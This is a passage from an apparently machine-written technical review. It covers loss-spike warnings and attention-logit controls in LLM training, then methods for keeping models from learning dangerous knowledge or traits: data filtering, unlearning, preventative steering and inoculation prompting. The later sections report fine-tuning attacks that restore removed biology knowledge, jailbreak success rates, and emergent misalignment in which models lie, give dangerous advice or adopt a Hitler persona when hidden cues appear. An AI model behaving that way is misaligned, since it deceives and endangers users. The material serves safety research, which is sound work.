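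For each rule, the researchers used one set of runs to choose a threshold that gave at most two false alarms per 10,000 updates. They then applied the same thresholds to 16 new runs, which contained 23 spikes. A warning counted if it came within the 500 updates before a spike.

One rule triggered the warning when roughness was low. Roughness is the typical change in the logarithm of the loss from one step to the next, divided by the logarithm's overall spread. Another rule estimated how many independent quantities were needed to describe the recent movement of the loss, and triggered the warning when the estimate was low. It treated each stretch of 20 consecutive loss values as a point in space and measured how fast the number of neighbouring points grew with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a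 surface.

| Signal | Spikes detected, out of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest recent loss | 23 | 2.34 |
| Correlation between successive residuals of the weight norm | 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Dimension estimate from the loss | 22 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Largest attention logit | 4 | 1.70 |

These results are consistent with the theory, but the more elaborate statistics may have picked up little more than a very low loss, which tends to come before a spike in these models. The second rule uses the correlation that the theory singles out. For a steady series with correlation ρ between neighbouring values, roughness equals √(2(1 − ρ)), so it falls from 1 to 0.14 as ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. But roughness is also low when a loss simply declines smoothly, and the first rule in the table did just as well using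 only how low the loss had fallen.

False alarms are also more common than they seem. The 16 test runs had 8,000 updates each, so a rate of 2.44 per 10,000 updates means up to 31 false alarms alongside the 23 real warnings. That would be acceptable if responding took little effort, but not if an engineer had to stop the run each time.

### A warning derived from the optimizer

Another approach is to work out what causes a spike and then measure the cause. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, traced some spikes to the way Adam adjusts its step sizes. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient g:

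vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. With a learning rate of η, the weight's effective learning rate is therefore η/√v. As training succeeds, the gradients and v shrink, so the effective learning rate rises. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9 and a curvature of 1, training becomes unstable when the effective learning rate exceeds 38. In the researchers' tests on such a curve, the loss spiked when η/√v reached about 38, whatever the value of η.

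Once the run crosses the limit, the gradients start to grow again. This should raise v and bring the effective learning rate back down, but v changes slowly. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, a gradient ten times √v raises v by only 10% and cuts the effective rate by less than 5%. With β₂ = 0.95, the same gradient cuts the effective rate by more than half. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, v kept falling for about 60 steps after the run crossed the limit.

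The proposed warning signal follows from a short calculation. If H is the matrix of curvatures and g is the gradient, a step of plain gradient descent changes the loss by roughly

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg.

The loss rises when gᵀHg/‖g‖², the curvature along the direction of the gradient, is greater than 2/η. This curvature can be much smaller than the sharpness, so the sharpness can exceed 2/η for a while without any harm. For Adam, the researchers first rescaled H to account for momentum and for the division by √v.

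Researchers trained a small network with Adam to reproduce the curve sin x + sin 4x, and its loss spiked seven times. The rescaled sharpness exceeded the limit at ten points in the run, but the loss spiked only when the curvature along the gradient exceeded it too. In a second test, on a transformer with about 10 million weights, the random choice of examples in each batch made the signal too noisy to use directly, so the researchers replaced each value with the smallest of the previous, current and next values. The filtered signal matched all seven spikes in that run, but calculating it requires a value from the following step, so it is more useful for confirming spikes than for predicting them.

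There may be little time to act on a warning. In another of their networks, the rescaled sharpness, which is the less reliable signal, crossed the limit at step 179, five steps before the loss jumped. The curvature along the gradient, which is more reliable, crossed at step 184, the same step as the jump, and so gave no warning.

An automatic controller can still use a signal that appears at the same time as the spike. Adam adds a tiny constant ε to √v, which keeps the effective learning rate below η/ε. In one experiment, raising ε from its default to 0.1 at step 184 eliminated the instability.

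They also trained a language model with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens. Training spiked several times, and they tracked the signal closely through one spike, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, where it again exceeded the limit. One spike is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. Calculating the signal for much larger models also takes a lot of computation. Lowering β₂ made spikes rarer in the same model without any monitoring, and several large language models already use values of 0.95 or below.

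### Why a large run gave so little warning

*K2-Horizon* describes a 375-billion-weight run in which a high gradient norm clearly helped to predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it. Karlov and Kravatskiy's rule for the gradient norm caught 22 of 23 spikes within a window of 500 updates. Both used the gradient norm, so the choice of signal alone cannot explain why results differ.

One likely reason is that the small models trained on the same examples many times. There are only 9,409 pairs of numbers to add modulo 97, and most of the small models trained on 30% of them. With 256 pairs per update, such a model trains on each pair about 725 times in 8,000 updates. Its loss can fall close to zero, where a change in the loss pattern is easy to see. A large language model trains mostly on new text, and its loss keeps varying with the difficulty of each batch.

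The spikes also differ in size. Every spike in the small models was at least a tenfold rise, whereas one of the recorded spikes in the large model was a 20% rise that lasted a single step. A spike that brief may have no build-up to detect.

Thresholds set on one kind of training run may not work on another. Karlov and Kravatskiy tuned and tested their spike warnings on the same task. In a separate experiment, they fitted a detector for deliberate changes to training on one image classifier, then applied it unchanged in other settings. It detected 26 of 87 changes and raised false alarms in 10 of 58 comparison runs.

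A single number for the whole model can also hide a change in one part. In the 187-million-weight model, gradients in certain layers became unusually small before the spike, but the large gradients of other layers could mask this in the overall norm.

The same gradient norm can give a long warning when the failure is slow. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, trained a small language model with Muon, an optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix about equally large in every direction. The gradient norm stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 until about step 56,000, then rose to 52 by step 64,000 and 609 by step 72,000. The loss was still healthy at step 60,000, at 3.03, but rose to 3.33 by step 70,000 and 4.31 by step 110,000, by which point Li considers the run to have crashed. An alarm on the gradient norm would have left tens of thousands of steps to act. Li presents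 the report as preliminary. The model was also small, so the contrast with the 375-billion-weight run could come from its size as well as from the kind of failure.

Researchers found all these warnings by looking back at runs in which nobody had acted on them. When someone does act on a warning, it is harder to tell whether the warning was right, because nobody sees how the run would have gone otherwise. Researchers can check by training a second, identical run without the intervention, but few developers could afford that for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

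### Limiting gradients and attention scores

The simplest triggered action is gradient clipping, which most large runs use. For a limit c on the gradient's norm, the rule is

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖).

With c = 1, a gradient of norm 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its size, while a gradient of norm 0.8 is unchanged.

Clipping protects against a sudden huge gradient but does much less against a slow drift, in which each gradient has an ordinary size. Adam also weakens the effect of clipping, because it divides each step by the usual size of the gradient. If clipping made every gradient ten times smaller, Adam's steps would stay almost the same.

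A fixed limit may also suit one stage of training better than another, so some methods adjust the limit based on recent gradients. *CAST* (2026) compares several of these methods by counting gradient spikes, which it defines as norms before clipping that are more than twice the median of the previous 100 steps. Between steps 501 and 5,000, there were 75 spikes with ZClip, six with AdaGC and one with CAST's own method. The choice of method therefore affected how often large gradients arose before clipping.

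QK-Clip acts inside the attention layers instead. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced it in 2025 with its language model Kimi K2. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute their own queries and keys. QK-Clip records the largest attention logit S in each head. If S exceeds a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, it computes

γ = τ/S

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. If S is 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights shrink by half and the logit returns to 100. Heads below the threshold stay unchanged. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. That is a strong result for a run of this length, but without a matching run that lacked QK-Clip, nobody can say how many spikes it prevented.

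Later experiments found that QK-Clip can fail at high learning rates. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, tested it with thresholds of 30 and 100 on models with about a billion weights, trained for 5,000 steps at three learning rates. At 0.0003, QK-Clip did about as well as the alternatives. At 0.003, the models trained worse with it than with other methods, and at 0.03 it could not keep training stable.

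They argue that the size of the logits matters less than how far they move in one step. If Q and K are the matrices of queries and keys and d is the length of each query, a small update changes the logits by about

(Q·ΔKᵀ + ΔQ·Kᵀ)/√d.

If the keys are ten times as long, the same change in the queries moves the logits ten times as far. The researchers therefore lowered the learning rate of the query weights as the key weights grew, and vice versa. This kept training stable even at a learning rate of 0.03, although QK normalization still did slightly better in models with ordinary attention. QK-Clip acts only after a step has produced an excessive logit, while the adjusted learning rates limit how much the next step can change the logits.

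Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, caused by the action that limited the logits. Motif 3 is a language model with 314 billion weights, in which five query heads share each set of keys. In preliminary experiments, splitting the reduction equally between queries and keys shrank the shared key weights repeatedly, faster than training could restore them, until they degenerated toward zero.

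The developers kept the trigger and changed the action. When G query heads share a key, they now multiply the key weights by γʳ and the query weights by γ¹⁻ʳ, where

r = 1/(1 + √G).

For G = 5, r is about 0.31. A γ of 0.25 then multiplies the keys by 0.65 and the queries by 0.38, so the logit still falls to a quarter of its previous value. The developers applied the rule every ten steps, with a threshold of 100 for most of pretraining and 200 when they later trained the model on very long texts.

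### Different faults, one route to failure

An engineer who sees an alarm often doesn't know which fault set it off. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a single action could stop failures with different causes.

The researchers first introduced a rounding fault on purpose. Fast attention programs process each row of attention scores in blocks, so they don't have to hold the whole row in memory, and carry running totals from one block to the next. Standard programs store these totals in FP32. The researchers stored them in the coarser BF16, and all six of their small language models collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400. Neither of two comparison runs with FP32 totals had collapsed by step 4,900.

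They then left the fault in place and corrected its effect on only some of the weights. At each step they calculated the gradient twice, once with the fault and once without, and used the fault-free gradient for those weights. None of eight runs collapsed when only the query and key weights received fault-free gradients. Seven of eight collapsed when the correction was applied only to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers.

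A second fault was outside attention. The researchers rounded the gradients of the feed-forward weights, or of another set of weights, to a coarse 4-bit format. The query weights again began to stretch their input increasingly in one direction, and all four runs collapsed. With QK normalization, none of four runs collapsed, although the rounding fault was still there. Errors that start in different places can therefore lead to failure by the same route, through the queries and keys.

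Errors that keep pointing the same way add up over many steps, while errors with random signs mostly cancel, so the size of an error does not determine whether it takes this route. When the researchers injected the first fault's natural rounding error into training, all five runs collapsed. When they randomized the error's signs but kept its size, none of four runs collapsed. When they halved its size but kept the original signs, all three runs collapsed.

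A precursor was hard to find because, at any one step, an error that ruins a run is the same size as a scrambled copy that does no harm. The spectral norm of the query weights, which measures the most they can stretch an input, was no better, because its range in healthy runs overlapped with its range in failing ones. The researchers settled on the attention logits, which come later in the chain. They take the largest logit for each query in four fixed test sequences, average these within each layer, and monitor the highest of the layer averages.

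Their controller, QK-Guard, checks this number every 50 to 200 steps. At the first reading above 30, it turns on QK normalization for the rest of the run. The researchers chose 30 from the gap between healthy and failing runs with the first fault, and never adjusted it for other faults or models.

In four runs with the first fault, the guard fired at step 600 or 650. Without the guard, the same four runs collapsed 100, 200, 550 and 900 steps after that point. The readings were already between 90 and 440 when the guard fired, because the logits had risen sharply since the previous check. A monitor that ran only every 250 steps would have checked at steps 500 and 750 and missed the fastest collapse, at step 700.

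Because the growth was rapid, the exact threshold also hardly mattered. Settings from 10 to 100 all triggered in time. One run with a slower fault collapsed at step 8,500 without the guard. With the guard, a threshold of 30 triggered at step 4,700, 100 at step 5,300 and even 1,000 at step 5,900, and none of the guarded versions collapsed.

The guard also worked in models that encode word order by rotating the queries and keys. In six pairs of runs, it fired between steps 6,100 and 13,400. All six unguarded runs collapsed, while none of the guarded runs had collapsed by step 15,900. In two further series of runs, on models with 350 million weights, all six unguarded runs collapsed, but none of the 12 in which the researchers intervened did.

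Attention logits gave warning of only 4 of 23 spikes in Karlov and Kravatskiy's experiment, but they worked here because the failure involved attention. A warning signal has to match the kind of failure, so a developer who monitors only one signal will miss other kinds. Xie and colleagues note that their guard would miss a fault located after the last attention layer.

### The same alarm with different actions

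Xie and colleagues kept the trigger and its timing fixed and changed only the action that followed, to separate the value of the action from the value of the alarm. The table shows the results for the first fault.

| Action at the trigger | Runs that recovered | Step of collapse in the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 700–1,500 |
| QK normalization | 4 of 4 | – |
| Limit on the size of queries and keys | 4 of 4 | – |
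| Smooth cap on attention logits | 4 of 4 | – |
| Same cap, but without its effect on gradients | 0 of 4 | 800–1,250 |
| Dynamic maximum | 0 of 4 | 1,400–2,550 |

The dynamic maximum is a published remedy for the rounding bias itself. It changes how the softmax calculation handles nearly tied scores, but does not change the queries, the keys or their logits. Turning it on at the trigger delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

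A different change to the softmax, a smooth cap on the logits, did work. It replaces each logit s with 30 · tanh(s/30), which cannot exceed 30. The cap also flattens the response to large logits, so almost no gradient passes through them to the query and key weights. To find out which effect mattered, the researchers kept the capped values but computed the gradients as if there were no cap. All four runs then collapsed, so limiting the logits was not enough while the gradients could keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

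General-purpose responses failed too. When the learning rate was cut tenfold at the trigger, training still diverged and ended at a loss of 6.65, compared with about 3.6 for the rescued runs. Training also collapsed again both times it was rolled back to a checkpoint saved after the trouble had begun, even with reshuffled data and a fresh optimizer state. Every run that collapsed had used gradient clipping from the start.

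In all these cases the alarm came in time, since other actions at the same step saved the run. But an alarm is useful only if the developer has an action that works at that moment. The last step at which a run can be saved depends on the action. At step 600, QK normalization could still save the run that was about to collapse at step 700, but the dynamic maximum could not. A developer who has tested only the alarm therefore does not know how much time it leaves to act.

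The action also determines how much harm a false alarm does. In one run without any added fault, the monitored logits rose above 30 but training did not collapse. In the guarded version, the guard fired unnecessarily at step 5,000, and the model ended with a validation loss of 3.37, better than the 3.60 of the unguarded one. In Li's experiment, a second run removed the part of each update that would have strengthened the dominant direction of the queries and keys. One attention head still reached a logit of 27,264, yet training stayed stable and the loss was 2.94 at step 120,000. High logits are thus an unreliable sign of collapse, but QK normalization is mild enough that a developer can respond to them anyway.

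Permanent QK normalization did just as well as QK-Guard, which is the main weakness in the case for the guard. Over 60,000 steps, none of the three runs with either method collapsed, and their final losses were almost identical. The guard would be more useful to a developer who has a reason to leave normalization out at first. Marin's developers initially left it out of their 32-billion-weight model, and a tested trigger might have added it sooner. But Xie and colleagues worked with deliberately introduced faults in models of up to 350 million weights, and it is still unknown whether a threshold of 30 would suit a model a hundred times larger.

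## Is it better to prevent unwanted behaviour during training or to correct it afterwards?

A falling loss does not show whether a model is learning to behave badly, so somebody has to define the bad behaviour and test for it. For example, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to score every answer, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Different cut-offs would have given different failure rates.

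A trained model can stop showing a behaviour that its weights still support, just as skipping a batch during training could hide a loss spike while the weakness stayed in the weights. A developer can undo a bad round of fine-tuning by returning to the checkpoint from before it, but the model then loses everything useful it learned in that round. Rollback can't isolate knowledge that the model picked up in small pieces throughout pretraining, because no checkpoint separates that knowledge from the rest.

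In the comparisons below, a model fails when it acquires an unwanted ability or trait. Removing that ability or trait from the finished model is therefore a response to failure, even if no user has been harmed yet.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out or taking it out

To prevent a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon, developers can remove texts on the subject before pretraining (data filtering), or pretrain on everything and then train the model to do badly on that subject (unlearning). A common unlearning method, RMU, changes the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass to one another. It pushes them toward a random direction when the model processes text on the subject, while keeping them nearly unchanged on other text.

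Unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to weights that initially contribute nothing to harmful answers but come to suppress them during unlearning. The weights that produce those answers can then stay largely unchanged. The proposed remedy is to freeze the potential suppressors, so that unlearning has to change the weights that hold the knowledge. The paper also sets a stricter standard, under which harmful answers must stay improbable after further fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

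That standard matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out biology related to weapons. The stricter filter removed documents that contained several terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. In the last stage of training, a milder filter ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

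To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best after-training safeguards, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. The contrast was clearest when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Training on general encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

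Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because the filtered models could read and use it. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

A filter that drops whole documents also loses harmless text and misses short unwanted passages in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In the milder version, the model still read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the stronger version,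 a placeholder replaced them.

A model with 1.8 billion weights, trained on text in which placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained on filtered documents was as bad as an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth. Both filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no measurable effect in other subjects.

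Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. The unlearned model started out much worse on medical text than the filtered ones, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

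Some researchers had expected filtering to make refusals harder to teach, since a model may need to know a subject to recognise a dangerous question about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The placeholder model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained on filtered documents refused both kinds almost equally often. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily give them different rules for two subjects that had both been filtered out.

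In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of their data. After every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step that raised the loss on the most medical of the removed documents. The table compares their largest models, with about a billion weights, to an unfiltered one. The second column shows how much medical text it took to bring each model's loss on medical papers down to the unfiltered model's level.

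| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

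Suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining was about 14 times as hard to undo as unlearning it afterwards, and it did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. But undoing it took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what the model had trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08%, the suppressed model answered medical questions at least as well as the token-filtered one, so suppression no longer had an advantage over token filtering. They also pretrained each model only once.

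These amounts are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, but the tests are not comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. Some of the improvement in prediction may come from learning the papers' style. The model in *Deep Ignorance* was also nearly seven times as large as Glarou and Jaggi's.

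A model's apparent ignorance at the end of training is a poor guide to how long that ignorance will last. In a smaller model, Glarou and Jaggi let the suppression steps share Adam's running averages with ordinary training. Medical loss rose by 25.23, compared with 8.11 when they kept the averages separate, but the model was easier to restore. Restoring it took 2.5 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times as many with separate averages. Sharing also raised the loss on biology papers by 54.10, compared with 2.02 with separate averages.

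Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. In two earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or too eager to comply, and that these behaviours therefore don't come from a small set of documents. Precise scientific facts do come from a few documents that a filter can find.

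### Steering during training or during use

For traits such as flattery, a developer can act on the activations instead of the data. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to compute one. The developer starts with a short description of the trait, such as "sycophancy", the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An automatic procedure then collects activations from two groups of responses, one with the trait and one without. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

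v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

Each layer gives its own vector, and the developer keeps the one that changes the model's behaviour most.

Inference-time steering corrects a finished model by subtracting cv from the activation h while the model writes an answer, where the coefficient c sets the strength. Preventative steering instead adds cv to h during fine-tuning and removes the addition before anyone uses the model.

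Adding a bad trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning can prevent the model from learning it, though this seems backwards. Suppose the activations normally sit at 0 along the sycophancy direction, and the fine-tuning examples fit best at 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activations sit near 4. If the training program instead adds a vector that raises the activations by 4, the examples already fit, so the gradient doesn't push the weights in that direction. The activations return to 0 when the program stops adding the vector. If the vector had added only 3, fine-tuning would have changed the weights to supply the remaining 1.

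In the original experiments, preventative steering suppressed bad traits even when models were trained on data that normally induces them, and it largely preserved general knowledge. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Runjin Chen and Arditi (2025) tried a harder case, where the developer wants the model to learn most of what is in the data. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Such training can also make a model more likely to make things up, because a new fact is as unfamiliar to it as an invented one.

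Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated (stated made-up facts) more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its earlier level. Doing so with inference-time steering reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also reduced general knowledge. Preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and general knowledge intact. Subtracting a vector from every answer evidently disturbs much more than the trait, while a vector present only during training does not alter the finished model's computation.

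Runjin Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering to data that would not have taught the model any bad trait. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their low starting levels to about zero, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. Judging by MMLU, a developer who suspects a problem in the data but isn't sure could steer anyway with little loss of accuracy.

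### A safety audit of preventative steering

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues audited preventative steering with three tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which MMLU does not measure. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and one Llama model on data that demonstrate either sycophancy or hallucination. They repeated the fine-tuning at steering strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3, in steps of 0.25, adding the steering vector at a single layer.

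Refusals changed much more than the usual measures of performance. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series, and the answers stayed coherent. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, one of the safety tests, that got a harmful answer. The trait scores started between 89% and 100%.

| Trait in the data | Model | Attack success at strength 0 | Attack success at strength 3 | Trait score at strength 3 |
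|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the change came at strengths up to 1.25, where every model's trait score was still above 96%. Stronger steering did not always help. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose again.

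Much of this improvement may come from steering undoing damage caused by the training data. At strength 0, attacks succeeded far more often against the models trained on hallucination data than against the same models trained on sycophancy data (61% versus 8% for Llama), so training on made-up facts had apparently weakened refusals by itself. The repair was also incomplete, since at the higher strengths the 7-billion-weight Qwen model still complied with 25–30% of unsafe requests on XSTest, another of the safety tests, and the larger Qwen model with 37–43%.

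Sycophancy steering changed refusals less, and the direction of the change differed between tests. On Llama, where steering suppressed sycophancy best, HarmBench attacks succeeded more often, but compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench result did not change and the result on StrongREJECT, the third test, improved from 67% to 61%, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Developers who each ran only one of the three tests could have reached opposite conclusions.

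Each number comes from a single run, without confidence intervals, so the increase from 8.2% to 11.9% on Llama could be chance. The drops of 39 to 85 points with hallucination steering are too large and consistent to be chance. But Tang and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector of the same size, so something other than the hallucination direction might have caused them. They also chose the steering layer in the larger Qwen model by scaling up from the smaller one, so it may not be the best layer.

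The audit cannot show whether preventative or inference-time steering is better. Tang and colleagues applied inference-time steering only to the original models, so they did not test it against traits that fine-tuning had put into the weights. It lowered the original models' trait scores from 4–34% to below 6%, usually with coherent answers. They did not run the safety tests with inference-time steering, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

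Differences in method may explain why Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination only weakly, while a steering strength of 1.25 was enough in Runjin Chen and Arditi's follow-up experiments. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, against data that directly demonstrated hallucination, whereas Runjin Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and used data consisting of true facts.

### When a narrow fault spreads

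A developer cannot compute a vector or write a filter for a trait that nobody expects, and fine-tuning can produce such traits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

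The spread is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one field and measured how often they gave unsafe answers in that field (p) and in another (q). The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of fields, the different models fell close to one line. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned in the first place.

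The choice of layers to train did change the slope β. In one comparison of spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when training changed only three early layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to 36% of do-it-yourself questions with the first slope and 26% with the second. Training only late layers is therefore a preventive measure that does not require a description of the trait. It did not help against sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers were trained.

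### Asking for the bad trait during training

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as preventative steering but needs only a sentence of text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on examples that began with an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then left the instruction out when they used the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

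Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. One of the datasets contained nothing evil, only odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. When the training data was flawed code, a similar sentence that did not mention the flaw had no protective effect, which fits this explanation.

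However, the trait can come back. Tan and colleagues noticed that an inoculated model gave misaligned answers when told "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues studied this systematically, comparing inoculation with mixing good examples into the bad data and with fine-tuning on good examples afterwards. With each remedy, the model looked safe in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a cue from its training.

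| Remedy | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with good chats | GPT-4o | Template for a code answer | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 good chats after insecure code | GPT-4o | Template for a code answer | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Training requests that give teaching as the reason for insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Mention of a class | near 0% | 7.1% |
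| Inoculation against several kinds of bad advice | Qwen2.5-7B | The inoculation prompt | 1.2% | 48.1% |

The first two rows have the same model, source of bad data and cue, and the later correction left much less misalignment than the mixture did. This favours retraining, although the runs may also have differed in the number of good examples. The misalignment left after retraining was still above the original model's 0%, and most of it came from two of the eight test questions, so a short test could easily have missed it.

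The other rows cannot be ranked against these because the models, data and cues all differ. The 48.1% overstates the hidden problem, since the cue is an explicit request for malice and the model may simply be obeying it in some answers. Misaligned answers after harmless cues are more worrying. GPT-4.1 models inoculated on insecure code gave such answers after "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that did not have this effect on the original model.

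In one experiment, inoculated models showed the unwanted behaviour more often when given the inoculation prompt than models trained without inoculation did. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that taught them to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler when a question asked for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, models claimed that name in 31% of such cases. Inoculated models seldom did, but the rate rose to almost 100% when the inoculation prompt was present. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close paraphrases of it restored the persona.

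Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its own reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written under the inoculation prompt. After this training, the prompt led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers, and harmless or opposite prompts led to none. Training on self-written answers also helped one other model but not a third.

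Replacing ordinary English with an invented word does not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned to associate bad behaviour with a special token. After fine-tuning on risky advice, every tested prompt containing the token increased misalignment, and even prompts that negated it often did.

Developers may be able to search for such triggers before release. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations under many prompts with its average activations during inoculated training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity in prompt wording. For a second trait, writing in capitals, similarity in wording did not help predict the behaviour, while the correlation for activations was 0.90. The evidence is limited to correlations in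 two sizes of one model, and someone still has to think of the prompts to test.

### What a developer can know in advance

Most of these preventive measures require developers to describe the problem before it appears. They have to choose a subject to filter out, a trait for a persona vector, or a flaw to mention, at least in general terms, in an inoculation prompt. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) argues that removing all harmful content from such large collections of text beforehand is unrealistic, and that even a list of things to unlearn will miss some of the ways users can ask for them. In its method, the developer specifies what the model should keep and trains it to forget everything else. That may suit a model with one narrow job, but a general assistant would lose most of its usefulness.

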